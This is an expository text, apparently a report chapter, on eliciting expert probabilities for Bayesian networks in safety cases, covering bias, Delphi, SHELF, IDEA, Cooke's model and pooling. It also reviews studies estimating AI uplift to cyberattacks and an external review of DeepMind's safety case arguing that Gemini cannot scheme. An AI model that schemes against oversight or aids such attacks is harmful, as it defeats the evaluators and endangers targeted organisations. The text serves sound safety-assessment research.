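Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, reports that the software maker BlackBerry QNX prepared a Bayesian network alongside its ordinary safety argument six times between 2010 and 2016. For its 2018 certification, the company dropped the network and asked its engineers to list every reason to doubt that the product was safe. They found more than 20 problems that the earlier cases had missed, with much less work. The new question probably contributed more to this result than dropping the network did, but the company's time was evidently better spent looking for doubts than building the network.

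A panel that still wants a network can fill all the tables by formula, then formally elicit only the most important entries. Drury and colleagues cite British government guidance that recommends this approach because formal elicitation is expensive. The panel needs to choose those entries carefully. The bottom entry in the hospital's table can change confidence in S by at most 0.02, so a search for the most influential entries could easily rank it last. But it is the only entry that applies if audits find that both supports have failed, and the one for which noisy-AND gives the wrong value.

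## Asking for the probabilities and combining the answers

Experts can give different probabilities depending on how they are asked. Suppose the hospital has chosen its six panel members and written down what "acceptably safe" means. It now needs six probabilities from each member: one for A (the test data represent the hospital's patients), one for B (clinicians catch the tool's errors) and four for the table for S.

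### A session from briefing to record

A facilitator runs the session and supplies no numbers. Beforehand, the facilitator tries the draft questions on one or two people who know the subject but are not on the panel, and asks them to point out ambiguous wording. Practitioners advise against asking more than about 20 questions in a day, so six will fit easily. Everyone on the panel receives the same evidence, such as the developer's test reports, the hospital's audits and published studies of similar tools.

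The session opens with a briefing of about an hour. The facilitator explains which decision depends on the numbers, how to express a belief as a probability, and which mistakes people commonly make. The panel then tries a practice question or two, preferably with answers the facilitator knows. If a radiologist is 95% sure of a range and learns that the true figure is outside it, they have reason to give wider ranges for the rest of the day.

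The panel next reads through the definitions together to find any that members interpret differently. For example, they may disagree about whether "clinicians" includes trainees on night shifts.

Each member then answers the questions privately and writes a reason beside each number. They may consult colleagues outside the panel, but not one another. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, warns that in a group, junior experts may defer to senior ones, and a forceful person may dominate without knowing more than the others. If everyone writes down an answer first, the facilitator has a record of what the junior members thought before they heard the senior ones.

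The facilitator shows the panel all the answers and reasons under code names, and starts the discussion where the answers differ most. People with extreme answers may have seen evidence the others missed, or may have misread the question. Where everyone agrees, the facilitator asks what could make them all wrong. The experts don't have to agree. If the discussion changes the wording of a question, everyone answers the new version.

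After the discussion, the members answer again, still privately. The facilitator then either reports these answers separately or combines them using a method the panel chose before anyone saw the numbers. The whole process can take up to six weeks by email, or as little as three days face to face.

The written record should contain the questions and definitions, the evidence file, everyone's first and second answers with their reasons, the method of combination and any dissent. Many organisations keep much less. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the NHS's adviser on treatments. Companies had used some form of expert elicitation in 23, but only four appraisals included details of the method, such as a questionnaire or transcript.

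### Wording a question about one entry

Each entry in a table is a conditional probability, and people easily answer a different question from the one asked. In the second row of the hospital's table, where the data are representative but clinicians miss errors, the first assessor's entry is 0.90. A hurried reader might instead estimate how often, among hospitals where the tool is safe, the data are representative and clinicians miss errors. That probability is 0.1620/0.9428, or 17%, on the first assessor's figures.

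An answer of 17% in place of 90% would probably attract attention, but some reversals are harder to spot. The software inspection described in the first section raises an alarm for 87% of the modules that contain the bug, and 73% of its alarms are genuine. An engineer who remembers that "about three-quarters of alarms are real" could enter 0.73 where 0.87 belongs, and the number would look plausible.

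Here are some bad ways to ask for the hospital's second entry:

| Wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Is the tool safe if clinicians are careless?" | Omits the test data, leaves "safe" and "careless" undefined, and invites a yes or no |
| "If the tool is safe, how likely are clinicians to miss its errors?" | Reverses the condition |
| "How likely is it that the data are representative, clinicians miss errors and the tool is safe?" | Asks for the probability of all three together, which is 16% |
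| "The developer puts this at 90%. What do you think?" | Suggests an answer |

A better version uses frequencies:

"Imagine 100 hospitals like ours that use this tool. In all of them, the test data represent the patients, and clinicians catch fewer than nine in ten of the tool's errors. In other respects, the hospitals vary as you would expect. In how many of the 100 is the tool acceptably safe, by our written definition?"

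This wording states the conditions first, as settled facts, and makes clear which group the expert is counting within. Many people find conditional probabilities easier to keep track of as counts. The wording includes the sentence about other respects because a hospital whose clinicians miss errors may also be short of staff or badly run. The entry should reflect what the expert would expect on learning that A is true and B is false, so an expert who pictures inattentive clinicians in an otherwise excellent hospital will set it too high.

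The 100 hospitals are imaginary, so the answer is still a judgement. If an expert objects that there is only one hospital to consider, the facilitator could ask for odds instead, such as "9 to 1 that it is safe". Fenton and colleagues mention evidence that many people make fewer errors with odds than with probabilities, but are unsure whether this extends to a child node with several states.

The bottom row is harder, because nobody on the panel has seen a hospital where the data are unrepresentative and clinicians also miss errors. It helps to ask the panel first to rank the four situations from safest to least safe. The facilitator can then ask how the worst one might come about. For example, the hospital might have merged with another that serves older patients, and lost half its radiologists. With a concrete story, the panel can say which of the tool's errors would reach patients, and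 compare the situation with the nearest case they know of. They may still have little idea of the probability, so the question should let them say so.

One format that does so is the four-step question, from a protocol called IDEA. For the frequency version above, the four steps are:

1. Thinking of reasons why the number might be low, what is the lowest it could plausibly be?
2. Thinking of reasons why it might be high, what is the highest it could plausibly be?
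3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

The expert gives the best estimate third, after the lower and upper limits, to avoid starting from it and setting the limits too close to it. Suppose a radiologist gives a lower limit of 70%, an upper limit of 95% and a best estimate of 85%, with 60% confidence in the range. To compare this range with other people's, the facilitator can scale it proportionally to a common confidence level, such as 90%. The lower limit becomes 85 − 15 × 90/60 = 62.5, and the upper limit becomes 85 + 10 × 90/60 = 100. Only the best estimate, 0.85, goes into the table, but the range shows how far it would be reasonable to vary that entry later.

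IDEA also has a three-step version for the probability of a single event, which leaves out the last question. The meaning of a range around such a probability is less clear, so asking for one is mainly useful for making people think about both sides before they settle on a number.

### Errors that careful people make

O'Hagan describes several tendencies that distort probability judgements, and tested some of them on people attending training courses. One is anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little. O'Hagan asked participants for the probability that more than 8 million people in England and Wales had called themselves Muslim in the 2011 census, and the probability that more than 2 million had. About 90 people answered the questions in each order. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both, on average, and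 this pattern held in all ten courses except for a single reversal in one.

An assessor filling in a table has many chances to anchor on an earlier answer. One who writes 0.99 in the top row may reach 0.90 and 0.80 for the next rows by adjusting down from it, and adjust too little. The facilitator could give half the panel the rows in reverse order. If the two halves' answers differ consistently, the order has probably influenced them.

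People also tend to judge events as more probable when examples come easily to mind. A radiologist who found a missed cancer last week may rate the tool's errors as more dangerous than one who did not. The shared evidence file partly corrects for this, because everyone can read about cases they did not see themselves.

People also spread probability too evenly over whatever categories they are given. O'Hagan asked two groups how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. The first group gave the lowest category, "less than 60", an average probability of 0.077. The second group saw that category split into "50 to 59" and "less than 50", and gave the two parts 0.104 in total. The sample was small, but older experiments had similar results. So if a child node has five states, three of them bad, experts may give the bad states more probability in total than they would give a single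 bad state. In a yes-or-no table, the same tendency would pull entries towards 0.5.

Overconfidence is the best-known problem. In some studies, the ranges that people gave with 95% confidence contained the true value as little as 65% of the time. O'Hagan suspects that this evidence exaggerates the problem, because researchers may choose quantities with surprising values. People may be overconfident partly because they do not distinguish between high levels of confidence. When O'Hagan asked course participants how long to allow for a 33-minute taxi journey to an airport, their first answers averaged about 90 minutes, whether he asked them to be 95% sure or "almost sure" that the time would be enough.

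In the top row of the hospital's table, the first assessor entered 0.99 and the second 0.95. They may both have meant "almost sure". The facilitator should ask each of them whether the tool would be unsafe in one or in five out of 100 such hospitals, and what would have gone wrong in those cases.

### One large table from one expert

In *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues (1998) describe in unusual detail how they filled a large table while completing the nuclear network that Fenton and colleagues had left unfinished. The table gave the probability that the design process for a reactor's safety system had been unsatisfactory, OK or good. It had five parents. The quality of the requirements, the designers' past competence and the complexity of the problem had three states each, while the adequacy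 of resources and the benefit from following design guidelines had two.

These make 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations. Each needs two numbers, since the third follows from them, so the table needed 216 judgements, not the 648 given earlier.

The expert first ranked the parents by importance, placing resources and guidelines last. Littlewood and colleagues then fixed those two in their better states and asked the expert for the probabilities for the remaining 27 combinations, which required 54 numbers. The expert worked on two or three combinations at a time, comparing them and readjusting the numbers until the trends looked right.

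For the other 81 combinations, the expert agreed some rules in words. For example, a shortage of resources should matter more when the problem is more complex, and neither resources nor guidelines should matter if the designers are incompetent. The team turned the rules into a penalty, *k*, which takes the same fraction from the probabilities of "OK" and "good" and adds it to "unsatisfactory". These are the penalties they chose:

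| Designers' past competence | Penalty for | Complex problem | Moderate problem | Simple problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Inadequate resources | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | No benefit from guidelines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | Inadequate resources | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | No benefit from guidelines | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Good | Inadequate resources | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Good | No benefit from guidelines | 0 | 0 | 0 |

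Suppose that average designers with a complex problem, adequate resources and useful guidelines have probabilities of 10% for unsatisfactory, 30% for OK and 60% for good. These three figures are invented. With inadequate resources, *k* is 0.4, so OK falls to 18%, good falls to 36%, and unsatisfactory rises to 46%. If the guidelines also bring no benefit, the formula multiplies the original probabilities of OK and good by 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and unsatisfactory rises to 51%.

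Three-quarters of the table therefore depends on the form of the penalty, a choice Littlewood and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". They note that they could equally have moved probability directly away from "good", which would have increased "unsatisfactory" and "OK" in proportion. In the example, if "good" still fell from 60% to 36%, "OK" would rise to 48% and "unsatisfactory" only to 16%, instead of the 46% their penalty gives. Both versions satisfy the expert's rules. The penalties also don't quite match those rules. One rule was that resources matter more than guidelines, but the two penalties are equal for average designers with a simple problem.

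To check the finished network, the team entered 15 sets of evidence, ordered roughly from least to most favourable, and plotted the results for the expert. The plot had a spike near the beginning, where the probability that the specification was "awful" rose from 15% to 46% when the manufacturer's own checks changed from looking unsatisfactory to looking good. An expert who sees such a spike may find a mistake in a table, or may decide that the spike really does follow from beliefs that seemed reasonable individually.

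Littlewood and colleagues also report entering zero in several places. When two of the four reports on the requirements were rated "superficial" and the other two "average", those zeros led the network to give a probability of one that the requirements were poor, and no other evidence could have changed that. Experts should enter zero only for something they consider impossible, and a small positive number for something they consider very unlikely.

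None of these checks compared the network with what happened to real systems, and Littlewood and colleagues describe it as a "first, unvalidated version". The expert could use the checks to see what the table implied, and found the work useful for examining their own criteria. Littlewood and colleagues asked only one assessor, so it is unknown whether another would have produced a similar table.

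### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

With several experts, the organisers also have to decide how much the experts should talk to each other and how to reach a final number. They can design their own procedure or follow a published protocol.

In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own, usually over several rounds. Because the experts never meet, the method suits large or scattered panels, and nobody can dominate the discussion. The classic version continues until the experts agree, but organisers have set the threshold for agreement anywhere from 51% to 80% of the panel. Answers can also converge without becoming more accurate, since people may just move towards the majority. EFSA uses a version with a fixed number of rounds, after which the organisers average the answers whether or not the experts agree.

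In SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, experts first give their own judgements, then meet with a facilitator to explain their differences and agree on a single answer. If they cannot agree, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing them all. Soares and colleagues suggest SHELF for subjects about which little is known, because the experts can learn from one another. SHELF needs an experienced facilitator, and the pressure to agree may hide uncertainty. O'Hagan adds that the agreed answer may be a compromise that does not represent anyone's belief.

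IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". According to Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018), experts first clarify what the questions mean, answer privately, and see how their answers compare. A facilitator then leads a discussion, in which the experts can exchange evidence without having to agree. Afterwards they answer again in private, and the organisers combine the answers by formula.

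Researchers developed IDEA partly in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Over four years, 150 participants each answered between one and 96 of the 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release a Kurdish leader from prison by a certain date. Of those who answered at least four questions, about three-quarters scored better for accuracy after the discussion than before it. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a later test, in which 76 people in eight random groups predicted 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef, and also concludes that the protocol improved their judgements. Both tests are good evidence for the value of discussion, but the events they used happened soon afterwards and anyone could check them, whereas entries in a safety case can rarely be checked so soon or so easily.

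Soares and colleagues found little or no empirical evidence for preferring one protocol to another, so the choice depends mostly on circumstances. IDEA seems sensible for the hospital because the six panel members can meet and have different kinds of evidence to share, and because the board would want to know if they disagree.

### Cooke's classical model

Delphi, SHELF and the usual form of IDEA treat the experts as equals. Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, thinks that organisers should test the experts first and give more weight to those who do well. In his classical model, experts answer "seed" questions from their own field that the organisers can already answer or soon will. The hospital could base these questions on other hospitals' audits that the panel has not seen. General knowledge questions are unsuitable because an early study found that scores on them did not predict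 how well experts performed in their own field.

The model gives each expert two scores. Calibration measures how well the expert's probabilities match what happened. Usually the experts give a range for each quantity, and the organisers check how often the true values fall inside, but the calculation is simplest for yes-or-no events. Suppose an expert gives a probability of *p* to each of *n* events, and a fraction *s* of them happen. The mismatch is

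*I* = *s* ln(*s*/*p*) + (1 − *s*) ln((1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*))

which is zero when *s* equals *p*. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, have a mismatch at least this large. To find it, the organisers compare 2*nI* with a standard statistical distribution, the chi-squared distribution.

Say that both of the hospital's assessors give a probability of 0.9 to each of 20 events. For the first assessor, 17 of the events happen, and for the second, who had a different set, 14 happen. The first has a calibration score of about 0.48, which means that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly about half the time. The second scores about 0.013. (The chi-squared comparison is rough for so few questions, so in practice software simulates the distribution.)

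The information score measures how far the expert's probabilities are from an uninformative answer. For yes-or-no events, the organisers can use the same formula to compare the expert's probability with 0.5. A probability of 0.5 scores 0, 0.6 scores 0.02 and 0.9 scores 0.37. Without this score, an expert could do well by answering 0.5 to everything if about half of the events happened.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a chosen limit get no weight. Both assessors have an information score of 0.37, so their weights depend only on their calibration scores of 0.48 and 0.013. The first gets 0.48/(0.48 + 0.013), or about 97% of the weight, and the second gets 3%, because of a difference of three events out of 20. The weighted tables give a confidence in S of 0.94, almost the same as the first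 assessor's own result.

Supporters of the model have more validation data than anyone else in the field. In 33 professional studies after 2006, organisers scored 320 experts on seed questions. Of these experts, 227 had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual limit for rejecting a statistical hypothesis, and about a third scored below 0.0001. But in 25 of the studies, at least one expert had an acceptable score. Among the ways of combining the answers, performance weights had the best overall score in 26 studies, averaging the limits of the experts' ranges in four, and equal weights in three.

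The 26 wins are less impressive than they look, because researchers used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. When researchers set the weights with some of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights still did better than equal weights, but by less. These tests are also weak, because a study that uses eight of its ten seed questions to set the weights has only two left for testing. In the forecasting tournament, which had many more questions, performance weights brought only a slight improvement. Nearly all the data on real experts come from people who use Cooke's model. Soares and colleagues, who know the model well, still see little evidence for choosing among the protocols.

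A seed question about how often radiologists overrule a tool may show who judges such rates well. It is much less clear that the answers show who can judge a table entry for the safety of a tool when two safeguards have failed, and organisers have no known answers to that kind of question. Soares and colleagues also warn that the weights may favour an expert who is well informed but biased.

The case for testing experts is therefore stronger than the case for weighting them. So many experienced people did badly that the hospital should not trust a single untested expert, however eminent. Asking colleagues to pick the best judges is no substitute for testing, because in the few studies that tried it, the experts whom their colleagues ranked higher tended to score lower.

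### Averaging, geometric pooling and agreement

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities by formula. The simplest formula is the average. Another is geometric pooling, which for two experts takes the square root of the product of their probabilities for "safe", does the same for "not safe", and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the second row of the hospital's table, √(0.90 × 0.60) = 0.735 and √(0.10 × 0.40) = 0.200, so the pooled entry is 0.735/0.935 = 0.786.

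| A | B | First assessor | Second assessor | Average | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.977 |
| true | false | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.786 |
| false | true | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.667 |
| false | false | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.103 |
| Confidence in S | | 0.943 | 0.833 | 0.888 | 0.901 |

If the hospital requires 90% confidence, the tool would pass with geometric pooling but not with averaging. O'Hagan cites a finding that no fixed pooling formula can meet two reasonable standards of consistency. With averaging, experts who pool their opinions and then learn something new may get a different answer from experts who learn it first and then pool. Geometric pooling avoids this, but if one expert enters zero, the pooled entry is zero, whatever the others think. Averaging is the better default because it is easier to explain to a board and less sensitive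 to one extreme answer. The panel should choose a formula before it sees the results, because otherwise somebody could pick the one that gives the decision they want.

The result can also depend on whether the panel averages the numbers in the network or the final answers. The two assessors agree about A and B, so averaging their tables gives the same result as averaging their final answers. If the second assessor had given A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.6, that assessor's confidence in S would have been 0.663, and the average of the two final answers 0.803. Averaging every number in the network first would have given 0.822. This is higher mainly because the second assessor thinks the bad rows more likely and also gives them lower entries, and averaging the parents and the table separately loses that connection. It is safer to calculate each assessor's network separately and pool the results.

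Averaging tends to cancel out experts' individual slips but not the errors they share, so adding experts does not always make the average more reliable. If five of the six panel members learned about the tool from the same developer's report, an error in that report affects all five answers.

Discussion, unlike any formula, lets assessors change their minds for a reason. Suppose the assessors discuss the second row and the first realises that the developer's tests left out the scans that the tool finds hardest. If the first assessor then accepts 0.60 for that row and keeps the other entries, their confidence in S falls from 0.943 to 0.889. The assessors still disagree about three rows, but both now have less than 90% confidence in S, so they agree about the decision, which is what the hospital needed. Pressing them to agree on the other rows would only risk one of them giving in.

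### When to report both tables

If the assessors do not change their minds, their average of 0.888 leaves out much of what the board needs to know. Two people who each gave 0.888 would have the same average, but here one assessor is well above the 90% threshold and the other is well below it. Neither believes that the entry for representative data and inattentive clinicians is 0.75.

The average also hides a way forward. The hospital can afford to ensure either representative data or vigilant clinicians, and the separate tables give these results:

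| Confidence in S | First assessor | Second assessor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 0.943 | 0.833 | 0.888 |
| With representative data ensured | 0.972 | 0.880 | 0.926 |
| With vigilant clinicians ensured | 0.971 | 0.905 | 0.938 |

Judged only by the average of the assessors' answers, either improvement would take the tool past 90%. But vigilant clinicians would satisfy both assessors, while better data would not convince the second. Since the first assessor considers the two improvements almost equally good, the board can choose vigilance without deciding which assessor is right.

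The hospital should report the tables separately whenever they lead to different decisions, or when the written reasons show that people disagree about how the tool causes harm. If the six panel members' answers fall into groups, it can report the groups instead of six tables, for example four members close to 0.94 and two close to 0.83, with each group's reasons. If the tables all lead to the same decision, the average and the range are enough. If the reasons show that people were using different definitions, the hospital should settle the definition and ask again rather than pool the answers.

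## What recent elicitations for AI systems did and found

The hospital's panel is invented, but since early 2025 researchers have asked real experts, or language models in their place, for probabilities to use in assessing AI systems. Most of this work concerns cyberattacks, and most of it estimates probabilities for risk models rather than safety cases.

A risk model traces the chain of events leading to a harm, and estimates how often that chain would happen and how much damage it would do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that a risk model is arranged by cause and effect, while a safety case is arranged as an argument. Both need conditional probabilities that nobody can look up. A safety case can cite a risk model as evidence, for example for the claim that the developer has estimated all the main hazards.

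### From puzzle scores to malware

Developers often test a model's hacking skills with a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025) investigated what can be inferred about crime from such a score. The study used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one.

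In the risk model, a criminal group attacks a large company. The study covered one step, in which the group has already got in through a targeted phishing email and must create and install malware. For each of five puzzles, experts estimated the probability that the group would succeed with help from a language model if that puzzle was the hardest the language model could solve. The answers form a conditional probability table with a single parent, the hardest puzzle solved. The organisers took the entry for a group without a language model, 25%, from professional forecasters.

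The organisers invited twenty experts. Eleven accepted, nine came, and two of those left after the first hour. The organisers discarded the answers of two people who had misread the question, which left seven sets of answers for the two easiest puzzles and five for the others. The online workshop lasted two hours and followed a compressed version of IDEA. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read about it and answer privately, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise their answers.

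These are the final estimates:

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28%, 29% | 25.5%, 25.5%, 30% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35%, 41%, 45%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 32%, 40%, 45% | 30%, 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 55%, 60%, 60% | 33%, 33% | 48% |
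| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues summarise the result for a model that has mastered the benchmark as 40–65%. But for the hardest of the five puzzles, every expert's final answer was outside that range. Two said 38% and three said 70% or more.

The groups disagreed about how to interpret the puzzle results. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that solving puzzles is weak evidence of success in practice, because puzzles are isolated problems and real malware has to handle many connected ones. More puzzles would not settle this disagreement, so Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real task, such as trials that compare people working with and without a model.

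The discussions may have made the split worse. For Just Another Pickle Jail, the range of answers shrank from 20 percentage points to 5 within Group A and from 3 to 0 within Group B, while the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. Either group alone would have reported near-agreement. An organiser who splits a panel into groups should therefore let each group read the other's reasons before anyone gives a final answer.

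Some of the spread in estimates arose because the question left out details. Experts wanted to know how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Murray and colleagues noticed that people made different assumptions when they answered. The puzzles also came in order of difficulty, and some participants said this made them feel they should raise their estimate each time. Answers such as 25.1% and 25.5% suggest that some experts started from the 25% they had been given and barely changed it.

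### Nine attacks as Bayesian networks

The workshop estimated that the models of the time, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, would raise the criminals' chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. Newer models are more capable. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55% of Cybench by late 2025, and much stronger models have followed. The workshop's table remains more useful than that estimate because readers can use its lower rows for stronger models. But the experts disagreed most about those rows, and the table can't be used to distinguish between models that solve every puzzle.

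The later paper extends the method to whole attacks. It covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a state, and represents each as a Bayesian network. The expected yearly loss is the product of the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Benchmark results are parent nodes of these quantities, so entering a model's score gives the expected loss.

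An attack succeeds only if every step does. If any step fails, the probability of success is zero by definition, so experts don't have to judge the rows in which several things have gone wrong, which are the hardest to fill in for a safety case. They only estimate how likely each step is to succeed if the earlier steps have succeeded. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the network cannot be used to estimate other probabilities, such as how likely one step is to succeed if another has failed, and that it leaves out partial success, such as an intruder who gets in but leaves traces that help the defenders later.

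The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, and followed the IDEA protocol. The network had ten uncertain quantities and five levels of benchmark performance, so a full set was 50 estimates, each consisting of IDEA's four answers and a written reason. Such a panel takes weeks or months, and the team saved time by not asking about steps that had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

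For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated AI's effect by answering as five invented experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then looked through its estimates for implausible values. The team also ran the model on the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with the human panel's.

The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply when the estimates are combined. If one panel's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are all half as large as another's, its expected loss is an eighth as large. In the full scenario, the human panel's figures implied a much larger increase in risk from AI than the model's did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

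The panels' agreement on probabilities is encouraging for filling in tables, which contain only probabilities, but some agreement was to be expected because both panels knew the probability of success without AI before they answered. If that probability is 70% and both panels think AI helps, their answers must lie between 70% and 100%, so they can differ by at most 30 percentage points.

The model was also less coherent. It sometimes estimated that an AI system able to solve a harder task would help attackers less than one able to solve only easier tasks, although the instructions said the stronger system could do everything the weaker one could. The human experts made mistakes too. One, apparently without noticing, gave an estimate for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure for attacks without it, and another gave the same answer at all five levels.

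A less obvious problem came from the width of the model's ranges. To turn a best guess and a range into an average, the team used the formula

mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones it had received for attacks without AI, which can lower the mean even when the best guess stays the same. For example, if the best guess for the damage from an attack is $1 million and the possible values run from $0.5 million to $19.5 million, the mean is $4 million. If an estimator keeps the same best guess and lowest value but gives a highest value of $1.5 million, the mean falls to $1 million. This helps to explain why AI appeared to reduce the risk in two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The model also wrote that AI tools could hinder skilled attackers, so the ranges do not entirely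 account for the reduction.

### Where the uncertainty came from

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a quantity such as the number of attackers has no such limit. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues found that no single factor dominated the uncertainty in the total in any of the nine scenarios, so better data on one factor alone would not have made the totals reliable.

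Part of the difficulty is that attackers rarely report their failures, and victims often keep quiet about attacks. Neither benchmark the team used tests social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), although several of the scenarios depend on it. No data link benchmark scores to success in real attacks, a gap that also divided participants in the malware workshop.

Some experts' ranges reflected this uncertainty better than others'. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range, unless they know something the others don't. Murray and colleagues scored how closely each expert's ranges followed this pattern, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. The low scores suggest that some experts' ranges carried little information, but they don't prove those experts wrong, since the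 whole panel could be far from the truth.

The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions. It published them so that other experts could say which ones they dispute.

### A network that still needs its numbers

AI companies have published thresholds at which they would restrict a model, but these often rely on words such as "meaningful" or "significant". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing such words with probabilities from Bayesian networks. In its phishing example, whether an employee opens a malicious email depends partly on how well the AI writes and how well the company filters its email.

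The entries in this network are illustrative and did not come from a panel of experts. Jackson and colleagues chose the nodes by reviewing published evidence. They found plenty of it, but concluded that there is no standard method for turning test results into probabilities. Where data can't replace judgement, they recommend an established elicitation protocol such as IDEA, SHELF or Cooke's.

They also suggest combining an expert's estimate with data by treating the estimate as if it came from a sample of imaginary cases. Suppose an expert thinks that 30% of employees would click on a link in an AI-written email, and the organisers give this estimate the weight of 20 cases, six of them clicks. A trial then finds that 54 of 100 employees click, which matches the rate in one experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite. The combined estimate is (6 + 54)/(20 + 100), or 50%. If the organisers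 had given the estimate the weight of 200 cases, the result would be (60 + 54)/(200 + 100), or 38%.

The result depends heavily on that weight, which Jackson and colleagues propose basing on the expert's own confidence. This would give overconfident experts the most influence. An expert's record on questions with known answers would be a better basis.

Jackson and colleagues think a finished network could show which new AI capability would do most to push the risk over a threshold, or which defence would reduce the risk most. They don't think it could show where the threshold should be, which they call "a societal, not statistical, challenge". The phishing example can't yet support even those comparisons, because they depend on the table entries. For now, the example is more useful as a list of what somebody would have to measure or ask.

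### Weighing evidence for a safety case

The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the first section described, wanted to know how strongly the developer's test results supported its claims. For each claim, they asked whether those results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. This did not require them to fill in a conditional probability table.

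The hospital could use the same method for A, the claim that the test data represent its patients. Suppose an audit finds that the patients in the test data are about as old as the hospital's own. An assessor thinks the audit had a 75% chance of finding this if the data are representative, and a 60% chance if they are not, because data can match on age and differ in other ways. The finding is therefore 0.75/0.60 = 1.25 times as likely if A is true. This raises the odds on A from 9:1 to 11.25:1, and its probability from 0.90 to 0.918. Confidence that the tool is acceptably safe rises from 0.943 to 0.948, just short of the hospital's 95% threshold.

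Suppose someone repeats the audit with the same patient records and gets the same result. If the assessor multiplies by 1.25 again, the probability of A becomes 0.934 and confidence in the tool becomes 0.953, so the tool passes. But the second audit added almost no evidence, because it used the same records.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains why the reviewers did not report probabilities in the main text of their review. Many of the developer's test results overlapped, and the probabilities would have been highly subjective. The reviewers also thought that a more precise calculation would not resolve the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use.

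They instead used five verbal grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. To choose a grade, they considered whether the tests were a reasonable stand-in for the ability, whether the model had clearly done badly on them, and whether a bad result meant that the model would also lack the ability in use. They found moderate confirmation for the narrow claims about how the model behaved in the tests, but only weak confirmation for the broader claims about its abilities in deployment, on which the safety case depends.

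The two reviewers who did this work said it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the outputs "were not directly useful". They recommend it to other reviewers if there is time.

Verbal grades are ambiguous, as "fair chance" was before the Bay of Pigs. A reader can't tell whether "moderate" means that the evidence is twice or twenty times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The reviewers could have given a rough range for each grade without pretending to be precise. Still, they were right not to multiply the numbers together. They also did not estimate confidence in the top claim, because they had found objections to the argument and the developer had not answered them.

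### Fifty copies of one model

Barrett and colleagues estimated probabilities for a safety case without any human experts. They started from a published template for arguing that an AI system could not give cyberattackers enough help to pose an unacceptable risk. The template lists reasons the argument might fail, and they wanted to know how probable each one was.

The panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. Each copy played one of 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or a policy analyst. The copies answered in rounds, as in a Delphi study, until the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points or they had completed five rounds. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed less from round to round. A copy that ignored the others' answers would therefore get the most weight, whether or not its answers were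 well informed.

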